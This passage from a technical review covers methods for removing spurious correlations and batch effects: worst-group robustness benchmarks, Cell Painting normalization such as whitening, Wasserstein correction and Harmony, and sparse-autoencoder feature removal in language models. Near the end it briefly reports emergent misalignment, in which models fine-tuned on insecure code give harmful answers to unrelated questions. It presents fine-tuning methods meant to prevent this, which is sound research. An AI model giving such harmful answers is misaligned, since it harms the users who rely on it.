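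The table compares these label-free worst-group accuracies (in percent) with those of BAM, which trains a model to exaggerate its bias and then gives extra weight to the examples that model gets wrong.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| NeuronTune | 92.2 | 83.1 |
| GERNE | 89.9 | 74.2 |
| BAM | 89.1 | 80.1 |
| uLA | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| XRM with group DRO | 86.1 | 88.5 |

The two methods that score lowest on Waterbirds score highest on CelebA. The figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little, but the reversal fits Asaad and colleagues' explanation. uLA and XRM construct substitute groups for the validation set, which matters most when that set has the same skew as the training data.

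Researchers have not agreed on how to make such comparisons. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) provides group labels for training and validation to every method it compares, on the grounds that all of them use group information to select the final model. This gives every method the same information, but the comparison can't show how well they would perform without the labels.

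True labels may not be enough either if the validation set is small. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods on scarce image data, as in medical diagnosis, and kept the spurious correlation extremely strong in the validation set. They found that the validation set had too few images from the small groups for reliable tuning and model selection. For example, if a group has ten validation images and a model's true accuracy on it is 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 13 points, which is more than the difference between most methods.

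Delzer and Bender also tested the methods that need group labels using guessed labels from SpRAy. This tool clusters heat maps of which parts of each image influenced the model, so that a person can label whole clusters at once. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't need group labels. It adds copies of training images, each changed just enough to reverse the model's decision.

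### Groups with no training images

A dataset with many varying attributes will not contain every combination of them. To test how models handle missing combinations, Tsirigotis and colleagues built sMPI3D from photographs of a robot arm holding a colored object. The model must name the object's shape, and color is the spurious feature. Every shape and every color appears in training, but each shape appears in only some of the six colors. The test set contains all combinations in equal numbers. For example, a model might see red cubes and blue spheres in training and then have to recognize a blue cube.

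The table shows average accuracy over all combinations, in percent. A model that got every familiar combination right and every new one wrong would score exactly the figure in the first row.

| Colors per shape in training | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of combinations seen in training | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Standard training | 31.9 | 47.7 | 71.9 | 83.1 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 31.2 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 82.2 |
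| JTT | 31.9 | 48.9 | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| LC | 31.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 | 94.6 |
| uLA | 59.6 | 80.5 | 91.1 | 98.1 |

Only uLA improved on standard training at every level. With three colors per shape, its score implies that it recognized at least 61% of the new combinations. LC improved on standard training only with five colors per shape and did worse with three or four. JTT and group DRO never differed from standard training by more than the variation between runs. Validation labels could not have helped any method here, because the validation set lacks the same combinations.

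Reweighting cannot make the training data resemble the test data if a combination of shape and color is missing from training. It gives each image a weight proportional to $1/p(y,z)$, where $p(y,z)$ is the frequency of that image's combination in training. If there are no blue cubes, their frequency is zero and there is no image to weight. Increasing the weight of red cubes or blue spheres does not show the model what a blue cube looks like. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images, because the smallest group is empty.

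Logit adjustment can in principle do better, because it does not need an image from every group. If only spheres and cones are blue in training, the added term rules out every other shape for a blue object, so the network does not need to learn that blue is evidence against a cube. When the term is removed at test time, the network can classify a blue object as a cube, provided what it learned about shape carries over to new colors.

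This is probably not why uLA did so well. Tsirigotis and colleagues also tried logit adjustment with the true colors, and it did far better than uLA on this test, so the stand-in had not recovered the color properly. They credit uLA's lead over the other methods in the table to self-supervised pretraining. The result is good evidence that pretrained features help with new combinations, but it does little to show that uLA had identified the spurious feature.

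### More than one spurious feature

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens when a model can take two shortcuts. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and objects, such as forest roads and cows, in the same proportions.

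The two features are independent for a given type of car, so both match the car in 90.25% of the training images and both conflict with it in only 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 8,000 training images, so both features conflict with the car in only about 20 of them.

Li and colleagues measure accuracy on images distributed like the training set and how far it drops when the background, the object or both conflict with the car. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) reprint Li and colleagues' results and add their own method to the comparison. Accuracy is in percent and the drops are in percentage points.

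| | Usual accuracy | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| LfF | 97.2 | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT | 95.8 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Sebra | 92.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 17.3 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

LfF and JTT reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. Chen and colleagues' proof about two spurious features would suggest this result, because a biased model's errors mostly reveal the stronger feature. The evidence that JTT increased reliance on the object is weak, since its accuracy drop for conflicting objects grew by only two points and varied by four or five points between runs. JTT also greatly improved accuracy when both features conflicted, so its overall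 effect was favorable.

Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can also increase its reliance on another in natural photographs. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled web images, have a Chinese watermark giving the name or contact details of a carton factory. When they added a watermark to every test image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark also affected CLIP, which had learned from hundreds of millions of web images and captions. In Kappiyath and colleagues' comparison, LfF and JTT cut the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark from 26.6 points to 17.6 and 15.7, respectively, but increased the drop on a separate test of reliance on backgrounds from 5.5 points to 8.1 and 6.8.

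Li and colleagues' own remedy requires a list of the shortcuts but not a label for each image. They train on images altered to change each listed cue, for instance by adding watermarks at random. This reduced the watermark loss to 6.2 points and the background loss to 3.8, but the method can't help with cues missing from the list.

### Ranking images instead of splitting them

Sebra does not use a list. It ranks the images in each class by how many spurious cues they seem to contain, instead of dividing them into matching and conflicting examples. Kappiyath and colleagues assume that an image with fewer spurious cues is harder to learn. Their procedure repeats three steps:

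1. Remove every image whose correct label the network now predicts with a probability above a threshold, and add it to the ranking.
2. Weight each remaining image by $p_y^{1/\beta}$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives its correct label and $\beta$ is a setting, so that training concentrates on the easiest ones.
3. Train on the weighted images, then return to the first step.

On UrbanCars, the network first learns the background. Removing images with the usual background from the training set then eliminates the main reason to rely on the background. The network next learns the accompanying object, and finally the car itself. The ranking can therefore separate images by object as well as by background.

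A second network then learns from the ranking. Training pulls together the internal features of images that show the same type of car but have different ranks, since those images probably have the car in common but not the spurious cues. It pushes apart the features of images that share both type and rank.

Kappiyath and colleagues checked the ranking on UrbanCars against the order implied by the true labels. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.12 for a ranking based on standard training. Without the weights in step 2, the correlation was 0.79, so removing learned images accounts for most of the improvement. Sebra's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, close to the 75.7% of group DRO with true groups and far above the 33.2% of standard training. Sebra lost about five points of accuracy on images like those in the training set.

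Sebra did not avoid the Whac-A-Mole problem on every dataset. On a version of CelebA in which smiling correlated with both gender and age, it cut the drop for conflicting gender from 22.7 points to 2.2, but the drop for conflicting age rose from 2.0 to 6.9. When both conflicted, the drop fell from 43.8 to 20.4. On ImageNet, Sebra reduced the watermark drop to 14.8 points and the background drop to 3.2.

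Sebra removes only one of the benchmarks' advantages, because Kappiyath and colleagues still assume a small validation set with group labels for tuning every method they compare, including their own. Its ranking also places mislabeled and unusual images at the hard end, among those that are supposed to have the fewest spurious cues.

Inspecting the ranking by eye can still be useful. By looking at the images Sebra had grouped together, Kappiyath and colleagues noticed that car color correlates with the urban label in UrbanCars, and bird color with the landbird label in the bird photographs. Neither dataset has group labels for these features, so the usual worst-group scores do not account for them.

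## Control samples applied to neural network features

Methods that guess the groups infer an unwanted dependency from a trained model's behaviour. Biologists who photograph cells under a microscope use neural networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, its *features*. Because they also run control experiments, they can instead try the geneticists' approach on these learned features.

In a typical drug screen, machines put cells into plastic plates with 96 or 384 small wells each, add a drug to most wells and photograph the cells. Some wells get only DMSO, the solvent that carries the drugs. Researchers want to measure each drug's effect on how the cells look, usually to find drugs with similar effects, because these may work in the same way. The hidden factors include the temperature that week, the strength of the stain, the microscope's lamp and evaporation from each well.

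### Control rows and control columns

An untreated well and a housekeeping gene are both negative controls, but the well is a control sample and the gene is a control measurement. In a table with one row per sample and one column per measurement, the well is therefore a row and the gene a column.

A control gene has a value in every sample, so it can show how much of the hidden factor each sample received. A control sample can't do this for any sample but itself. In the genomics notation, the features of an untreated well and a treated well are

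$$y_{\text{untreated}} = z\,\Gamma^{T} + e, \qquad y_{\text{treated}} = x\,\beta^{T} + z\,\Gamma^{T} + e$$

The analyst can use many untreated wells to learn $\Gamma$, the directions in which the hidden factors move the features. But $z$, the amount of each factor in a particular treated well, remains unknown. If a treated well lies three units further along one of those directions than the average untreated well, either the drug or the hidden factor could have moved it.

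The analyst can give less weight to the feature directions along which untreated wells vary, but this also weakens any drug effect along them. If the batches are labeled, the analyst can instead assume that treated and untreated wells from the same batch had the same value of the confounding factor $z$, and subtract the untreated value from the treated one. For example, if a feature measures 5 with drug A and 2 in untreated wells on the same plate, and 7 with drug B and 4 in untreated wells on another plate, both drugs have an effect of 3. This works even if each drug was on only one plate, because both plates also contain untreated cells. Geneticists include reference samples in every batch for the same purpose.

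Control samples have to meet three requirements:

- The untreated cells must be biologically alike in every batch. Otherwise the analyst will treat real differences as unwanted.
- The hidden factors must vary among the untreated wells as they do among the treated ones. Yan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Triple-effect correction for Cell Painting data with contrastive and domain-adversarial learning*, describe effects of a well's row and column that come on top of batch effects. If every control is in an edge column, the controls share an edge effect that most treated wells lack.
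- The hidden factors must change treated cells in the same way as untreated ones.

*How to Normalize Cell Painting Data* (Senft, 2022) recommends using at least 16 untreated wells per plate to put plates on a common scale, and preferably more if the wells are all in one row or column.

### Typical Variation Normalization

Ando, McLean and Berndl (2017), in *Improving Phenotypic Measurements in High-Content Imaging Screens*, started with a network trained on about 100 million consumer photographs, but never on cells, to place similar objects close together. They cut out a small image around each cell nucleus and ran the network separately on the three stains, for DNA and two structural proteins. Each stain gave 64 numbers, so each cell had 192 features.

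Their correction, Typical Variation Normalization (TVN), then works as follows:

1. Collect the features of all untreated cells and subtract their average, $\mu$.
2. Find the principal components of these features, keeping all of them. This gives a set of perpendicular axes $V$ and the variance of the untreated cells along each axis, $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$
3. Divide each axis by the square root of its variance, so that the untreated cells have variance 1 in every direction.
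4. Apply the same map to every cell, treated or not: $\tilde x = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^{T}(x-\mu)$, where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the variances.
5. Within each batch, apply a further linear map that makes the covariance of its untreated cells match that of all untreated cells. This is *correlation alignment*, or CORAL.

Only step 5 needs batch labels. The first four steps, known as *whitening* or *sphering*, require only knowing which wells were untreated.

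Whitening shrinks the directions in which untreated cells already vary a lot, on the idea that they are a poor guide to what a drug does. But a drug can also act in those directions. If untreated cells have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another, whitening divides the first axis by 3. A real effect of size 3 along that axis shrinks to 1, while an equally large effect along the other axis stays at 3.

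Whitening can change which drugs look alike. Suppose one drug moves the cells by (3, 1) and another by (3, −1). The cosine similarity between these effects, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.8. After whitening, the effects are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the similarity is 0. This is an improvement if the shared shift of 3 came from testing both drugs in the same week, but if it came from a shared biological mechanism, whitening has hidden the similarity the researchers were looking for.

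The review *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025) describes sphering as assuming that untreated wells differ only for technical reasons. Ando and colleagues acknowledge that untreated cells also vary for biological reasons. For example, some are about to divide and others have just divided, and a drug that stops cell division would shift cells along the same axis of variation.

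Whitening removes no information, because multiplying each axis by the number that divided it reverses the transformation. A classifier trained on the whitened features can learn to do this, so whitening helps only with methods that compare distances or angles directly.

### Matching drugs by mechanism

Ando and colleagues tested TVN on BBBC021, a public screen of breast cancer cells. It has 103 treatments, each a drug at one dose, from 38 drugs with 12 known mechanisms. For each treatment, they found the most similar treatment that used a different drug, and counted how often the two had the same mechanism. Because drugs with the same mechanism were often in the same batch, they also ran a stricter test that excluded matches within a batch, which left 92 treatments.

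One check replaced every treatment's features with those of an untreated well in the same row of the plate. These mock treatments contain no drug effect, so a method that scores above chance on them must be using batch or position. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Real: other drug | Real: other drug and batch | Mock: other drug | Mock: other drug and batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network features with TVN | 96 | 95 | 11 | 10 |
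| Hand-designed features, corrected for lighting | 90 | 85 | – | – |
| Hand-designed features, factor analysis | 94 | 77 | 16 | 14 |
| Hand-designed features, averaged | 83 | 58 | 23 | 5 |
| Chance | | | 9 | 11 |

Factor analysis came within two points of TVN on the easier test but fell 18 points behind on the stricter one. The rows differ in their features as well as their normalization, so TVN may not account for the whole difference.

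Ando and colleagues also checked the assumption behind the method. Batch differences among untreated cells were largest along the high-variance axes. When they discarded those axes and kept only 20% to 30% of the total variance, accuracy on the easier test could still exceed 90%. When they discarded the low-variance axes instead, accuracy could fall well below 90% even with more than 75% of the variance left. So the high-variance axes, which whitening shrinks, contained little information about drugs in this screen. They caution that the screen was small and used a single cancer cell line.

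### A separate map for each batch

Whitening applies one map to all batches. Tabak, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Nuisance Variation using Wasserstein Distance*, instead gave each batch $d$ its own map, $A_d(x)=M_dx+b_d$, which can shift, stretch and rotate the features. The maps start out changing nothing. Training then adjusts them to reduce

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} W\big(A_i(\nu_i),A_j(\nu_j)\big)$$

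where $N$ is the number of batches, $\nu_i$ is the distribution of untreated cells in batch $i$, and $W$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least effort needed to move one cloud of points onto another.

The Wasserstein distance captures more than differences in averages and covariances. An appendix to the journal version, *Correcting nuisance variation using Wasserstein distance*, gives an artificial example with two batches, each containing a large and a small subgroup of cells. After a correction that matched only averages and covariances, the corresponding subgroups were 1.0 and 0.91 combined standard deviations apart. Correction with the Wasserstein distance left gaps of 0.41 and 0.36.

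The method can also remove too much. If every map shrank its batch to the same point, the distance between batches would be zero, but so would all differences between drugs. Tabak and colleagues therefore stopped training early, when drugs with the same known mechanism grouped together best. They chose when to stop for each drug using the mechanisms of the other drugs. The correction needs batch labels and, in this form, a set of drugs whose mechanisms are known.

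The table shows, in percent, how often the nearest match from another drug and batch had the right mechanism, and how often a simple classifier correctly identified the batch of an untreated cell. The "starting point" for the learned features is whitening without CORAL.

| | Learned: mechanism | Learned: batch | Hand-designed: mechanism | Hand-designed: batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90.2 | 63.6 | 73.6 | 33.9 |
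| CORAL | 92.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 | 33.3 |
| Wasserstein correction | 92.6 | 43.2 | 73.5 | 30.0 |

On learned features, the Wasserstein correction removed much more information about the batch than CORAL did, but it was no better at matching drugs. CORAL left the batch as easy to predict as before, probably because it matches the batches' covariances but not their averages. Whitening without any batch labels gave most of TVN's performance on this screen (first row).

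The learned features contained more information about the batch than the hand-designed ones, yet they matched drugs across batches far better. A classifier's accuracy in predicting the batch is therefore a poor measure of how much the batch distorts comparisons between drugs. With further training, the batch became still harder to predict, but the groups of drugs with the same mechanism became less distinct.

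### Several laboratories and microscopes

All the batches in that screen came from one project. In *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling*, Arevalo, Su and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on data from JUMP, a consortium whose twelve laboratories tested more than 140,000 drugs and genetic changes. The laboratories used Cell Painting, a standard procedure in which six dyes mark eight parts of the cell. The features came from CellProfiler, a program that computes thousands of hand-designed measurements, so this comparison doesn't directly test learned features.

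Arevalo and colleagues compared ten correction methods in five scenarios, ranging from one laboratory to five with different microscopes. They scored each method on how well it mixed the batches and how well it kept samples of the same compound together. The combined score gave slightly more weight to the second measure, because a method that erased all differences between samples would mix the batches perfectly.

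Harmony, a method from single-cell genetics, was among the best in every scenario. It sorts samples into clusters that each contain as many batches as possible, moves the batches within each cluster towards each other, and repeats. In the preprint, which compared seven methods, Harmony consistently came first. The published version added more methods and ranked Seurat RPCA, which matches similar samples across batches, alongside Harmony. Another version of Seurat scored highest in the test with 302 compounds and several microscopes.

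Nine of the ten correction methods compared, including Harmony and Seurat, need batch labels. Sphering instead needs untreated wells, which none of the others require. Within one laboratory, sphering did about as well as the other methods. Across three laboratories it did not improve on the baseline, and with several types of microscope and 302 compounds it did worse than the baseline. The baseline already rescaled each plate by its untreated wells, which requires knowing which plate each well is on.

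A simple example suggests why whitening struggles here. Suppose two laboratories have the same number of untreated wells, which along one axis average 3 in one laboratory and −3 in the other, with variance 1 in each. The pooled variance is $1 + 3^2 = 10$, so whitening divides values on that axis by about 3.16. This shrinks the gap between the laboratories from 6 to 1.9, but it also shrinks the standard deviation within each from 1 to 0.32, so the laboratories are still six standard deviations apart. Any drug effect along that axis shrinks by the same factor. With batch labels, the analyst could close the gap by subtracting each laboratory's average.

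In the hardest scenarios, where the data had more than a few hundred compounds and came from more than one type of microscope, clear batch effects remained after every correction.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Ravi, Vadvalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Batch Correction for Cell Painting via Batch-Dependent Kernels and Adaptive Sampling*, made a similar comparison in eight scenarios, three of which used learned features. Their method, BALANS, needs batch labels. It averages each sample with its closest matches and measures closeness separately for each batch, so samples from a distant batch can still count as matches. The table shows three of the eight scenarios, one of them with learned features. The scores combine batch mixing and biological signal, and the best possible score is 1.

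| | No correction | Sphering | Harmony | BALANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features, mild batch effects | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| CellProfiler, three laboratories | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| CellProfiler, five microscopes, over 80,000 compounds | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Sphering performed slightly better than Harmony on these learned features. But the scenario that used them had the mildest batch effects of the three, so the result doesn't establish that sphering suits learned features better.

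Two other studies compared learned features with corrected hand-designed ones. In *Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images* (2025), several networks beat CellProfiler at matching repeats of the same compound, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers whitened each plate's features using its untreated wells. The networks had apparently done better because they were less sensitive to batch effects, not because they were better at detecting what drugs do. The paper's own network, MICON, kept its lead. *MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) scored a wide range of methods at increasing levels of batch effect and found that no network beat classic image analysis in every setting.

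Researchers now often combine the two kinds of correction. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) whitens a network's features using only the untreated wells, reduces them to 50 principal components and then applies Harmony. *Improving Molecular-Morphology Contrastive Pretraining using Deep-Learning-based Morphology Profiles* (2026) uses CORAL to match each source's untreated wells to those of one reference source, and reports that without this step the features mainly reflect the data's source. Both procedures need batch labels.

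A method that uses batch labels to remove batch effects may "correct" data that have none. Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, randomly assigned cells to made-up batches and applied eight methods. Five changed the data substantially. Harmony and ComBat changed the data least, which is a further reason to prefer Harmony, although this test used gene measurements, not images.

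### Clean and corrupted copies

Researchers can also make their own replicates by corrupting images. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, did this with BloodMNIST, a set of 17,092 microscope images of eight types of blood cell. They applied 11 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five severity levels and recorded the 512 features in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 network.

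For each image, they subtracted the features of the clean copy from those of the corrupted copy:

$$\Delta = Z_{\text{corrupted}} - Z_{\text{clean}}$$

Both copies show the same cell, so whatever differs must come from the corruption. They stacked the differences for all 55 combinations and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions $V_k$ in which the differences varied most. They then removed those directions from the features of each corrupted image,

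$$\tilde z = z - V_kV_k^{T}z$$

and passed the result to the original classifier without retraining it.

Removing the corruption directions lowered accuracy for a network with ordinary regularization, because 61% of the variation caused by corruption lay in the directions the network used to tell cell types apart. For example, suppose the class signal is (1, 0) and the corruption direction is (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction leaves a signal of (0.64, −0.48), which is shorter and points in a different direction, so the original classifier may misclassify it. If the corruption direction were (0, 1), removing it would leave the signal unchanged.

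Kirti and Zylberberg therefore trained another network with a penalty that keeps noise away from the class signal:

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Phi^{T}\big(\Psi-\Phi\,\Omega^{-1}\Phi^{T}\big)\Phi\Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ holds the directions related to the class labels, $\Psi$ measures the overall variation of the features, and $\Omega$ holds the class frequencies. The expression in the inner brackets is the variation among images of the same class, so the penalty is large when images of one class differ along directions that distinguish the classes. It does not limit variation in other directions.

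With this penalty, only 16% of the corruption's variation lay in the class directions. Before any directions were removed, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 57.9% to 61.0%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed (97.4% compared with 97.8%). Removing ten directions, estimated on separate validation images, then raised accuracy on corrupted test images from 60.9% to 69.3%. When Kirti and Zylberberg estimated the directions on the test images themselves, accuracy reached 76.4%, but they call this figure optimistic because the estimate and the score used the same images.

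The 8.4-point gain recovers less than a quarter of what this network lost to corruption. Some of the rest may be impossible to recover, because heavy blur destroys detail that correcting the features cannot restore.

To test transfer, the experimenters estimated the directions from one kind of corruption at a time and removed them from images with each of the 11 kinds. The directions were largely specific to the corruption. The 69.3% figure therefore applies to the corruptions used to estimate the directions, and removing them would probably help much less with a new kind. The evidence is also limited to one type of network, with three training runs for each penalty.

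Jacob and colleagues applied the same logic to replicates in gene studies, but they also had control genes, so they could subtract from each sample only as much of each effect as it contained. Kirti and Zylberberg had no equivalent of control genes, so they removed the whole direction from every image.

Measuring a tumour in two laboratories can reveal any influence that differs between them, including one that nobody had thought of, whereas a corrupted copy of an image can reveal only the corruption that the experimenter chose and coded. With corrupted copies, the method therefore requires someone to name the unwanted influence and find a way to imitate it, though it doesn't need a batch label or a record of which images are corrupted.

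### Facts that inputs and labels lack

In Lin and colleagues' counterexample, the label matches $X_1$ in 75% of cases and $X_2$ in 85%, and inputs and labels alone can't show which of the two is spurious.

Suppose we add pairs of pictures that show the same object under different conditions. The spurious feature, whether $X_1$ or $X_2$, changes within some of the pairs, while the other feature never does. The pairs therefore show which feature is spurious, even though the frequencies in the original data are unchanged. This works because each pair was made by keeping the object the same.

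Two examples with the same class label are not necessarily replicates, since two pictures labeled "waterbird" may show a gull and a pelican. In Lin and colleagues' illustration, two random examples with the same label differ in $X_1$ 37.5% of the time and in $X_2$ 25.5% of the time. If $X_1$ is the reliable feature, an analyst who treated such examples as replicates would find it less stable than $X_2$ and discard it.

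Kirti and Zylberberg's penalty is limited by itself because it uses only inputs and labels. If one hospital supplied most of the images of one cell type, its stain would count as part of the class signal. Their experiment doesn't test this case, since they corrupted every cell type alike. The paired copies could still expose the stain's direction if the experimenters had thought to imitate the stain.

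Untreated wells are more like paired copies than like a class of birds, because the label "DMSO" means that they contain the same kind of cell and no drug. Differences between batches of these wells are therefore unwanted. Any drug that appears in several batches can serve the same purpose. The Wasserstein method can use such drugs, but on BBBC021 it used only untreated wells because nothing else recurred across the batches.

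Features that never vary among the controls or within the pairs stay undecided, much as a control gene is useless if the hidden factor doesn't affect it. Using these data also requires assuming that nothing of interest changed. If the DMSO in one batch were contaminated, for example, the images would not show whether the resulting difference was biological.

### Where the linear model stops fitting

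In the genomics model, a hidden factor adds the same amount to a gene's measurement whatever the target is. This isn't always true of neural network features. Many have the form $\max(0, s+b)$, where $s$ might come from the cell and $b$ from the batch. Suppose $b$ is 0 in one batch and 1 in another. If $s$ is −2 for untreated cells, the feature is 0 in both batches, so the controls show no batch effect. If a drug raises $s$ to 2, the feature is 2 in one batch and 3 in the other, and a correction based on the controls would miss the difference.

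The reverse case is worse, because subtracting the controls' difference creates a batch effect in the treated cells. If $s$ is 2 for untreated cells and the drug lowers it to −2, the controls differ by 1 between batches, but the treated cells don't differ at all.

Tabak and colleagues state that their method assumes a batch affects all its treatments in the same way, and they don't expect their simple maps to be adequate in general. Harmony relaxes this assumption somewhat because it can move a batch by different amounts in different clusters.

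Learned features also lack an equivalent of the control gene. Geneticists can choose a housekeeping gene because they know what it does in the cell, but nobody knows in advance that a particular network output won't respond to a drug. The majority argument from genomics, which requires most measurements not to respond, is no easier to apply, because a drug that changes a cell's shape may move nearly all 192 features. Ordinary factor analysis is less suitable too, because it assumes that the noise in each measurement is independent, and network features are often strongly correlated for reasons unrelated to batch.

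To check how well a correction fitted only on untreated wells works on treated wells, the analyst can measure whether it brings repeats of the same drug from different batches closer together. JUMP allows this check because its laboratories ran a plate of the same 302 compounds with every batch. If the correction aligns the untreated wells but the repeats stay apart, the batch must affect treated and untreated cells differently.

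## Studies of language models, reward models and human judgment

Control samples work because the experimenter knows in advance what they contain. People who oversee a language model rarely have such samples, but they may be able to recognize an unwanted dependency or say what a good answer should depend on. Several methods use that judgment in place of group labels.

### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

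A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. Single entries in the list, called neurons, rarely have a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations $x$ as

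$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. The term $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the $f_i$, so only a few features are active on any one input. A person can interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. The error term held 1% to 15% of the variance in their autoencoders, and nobody can inspect a dependency contained in it.

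Marks and colleagues used these features to correct a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. There were no conflicting examples, so methods that infer groups from a model's errors had nothing to find. Their procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.
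2. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
3. Read examples of text that activates each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant.
4. Set those features to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The table shows accuracy in percent on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column measures how often the classifier's output matches gender instead of profession, so 50 is ideal.

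| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Human judgment did at least as well as gender labels at choosing which features to remove, but only because people could interpret the features. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

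Nothing in the training data distinguished gender from profession, so the researchers had to rely on their own knowledge that a man can be a nurse. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT does not require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but they had built this dataset and knew that the signal was gender. An overseer who had never thought of gender would have had a harder task, though probably not a very hard one, since features that respond to "she" are easy to recognize.

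Later work automated the inspection. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) gave the job to a language model, which picked out influential features that it rated as unrelated to the desired concept. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing them achieves:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

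Here $A$ is accuracy, and "balanced" refers to a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT without retraining would score $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)$, or about 0.86.

*SAEBench* (2025) turned this into a standard test for autoencoders, but dropped the language model because of its cost and possible biases. It instead chooses features using a classifier trained to predict the spurious signal, which requires labels for that signal. *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses this test. The test's scores measure whether gender and profession occupy separate features, not whether an overseer without gender labels would recognize the right ones. However, *SAEBench* reports that both people and a language model found that the chosen features fit the intended concepts.

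*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tests the judgments more directly with a matched comparison. During fine-tuning of ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, blocking features labeled as artifacts improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number labeled as related to mortality made them worse. The labels therefore contained information about which features to remove.

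### Blocking a direction during training

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, can give a model unintended traits. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to prevent such side effects. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes CAFT as taking directions that someone has labeled as unwanted and removing them from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The model then has to learn the task without them.

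Removing features after training may be too late. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) examined a model that had learned to produce what its training data warned against. Setting four implicated features to zero during text generation left the rate of unwanted output at 88%. Fine-tuning with the same features held at zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability. According to the paper, the association was spread over many features and pathways, so others made up for the missing four.

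Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT needs labels for the unwanted concept and may delete information the task needs. Their own method, GRASP, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the strongest single pattern in that change, $uv^{T}$.
3. Start again from the original model, and at every training step subtract the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along the pattern: $g-\langle g,uv^{T}\rangle uv^{T}$.

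This method prevents the model from learning to rely on the pattern more than it already did. It doesn't change the existing features, unlike the projections that removed corruption directions from cell images.

The method assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, while a complex task pushes them in many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the overlap between the pattern found and the true one is at least

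$$1-\frac{2\,\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}}$$

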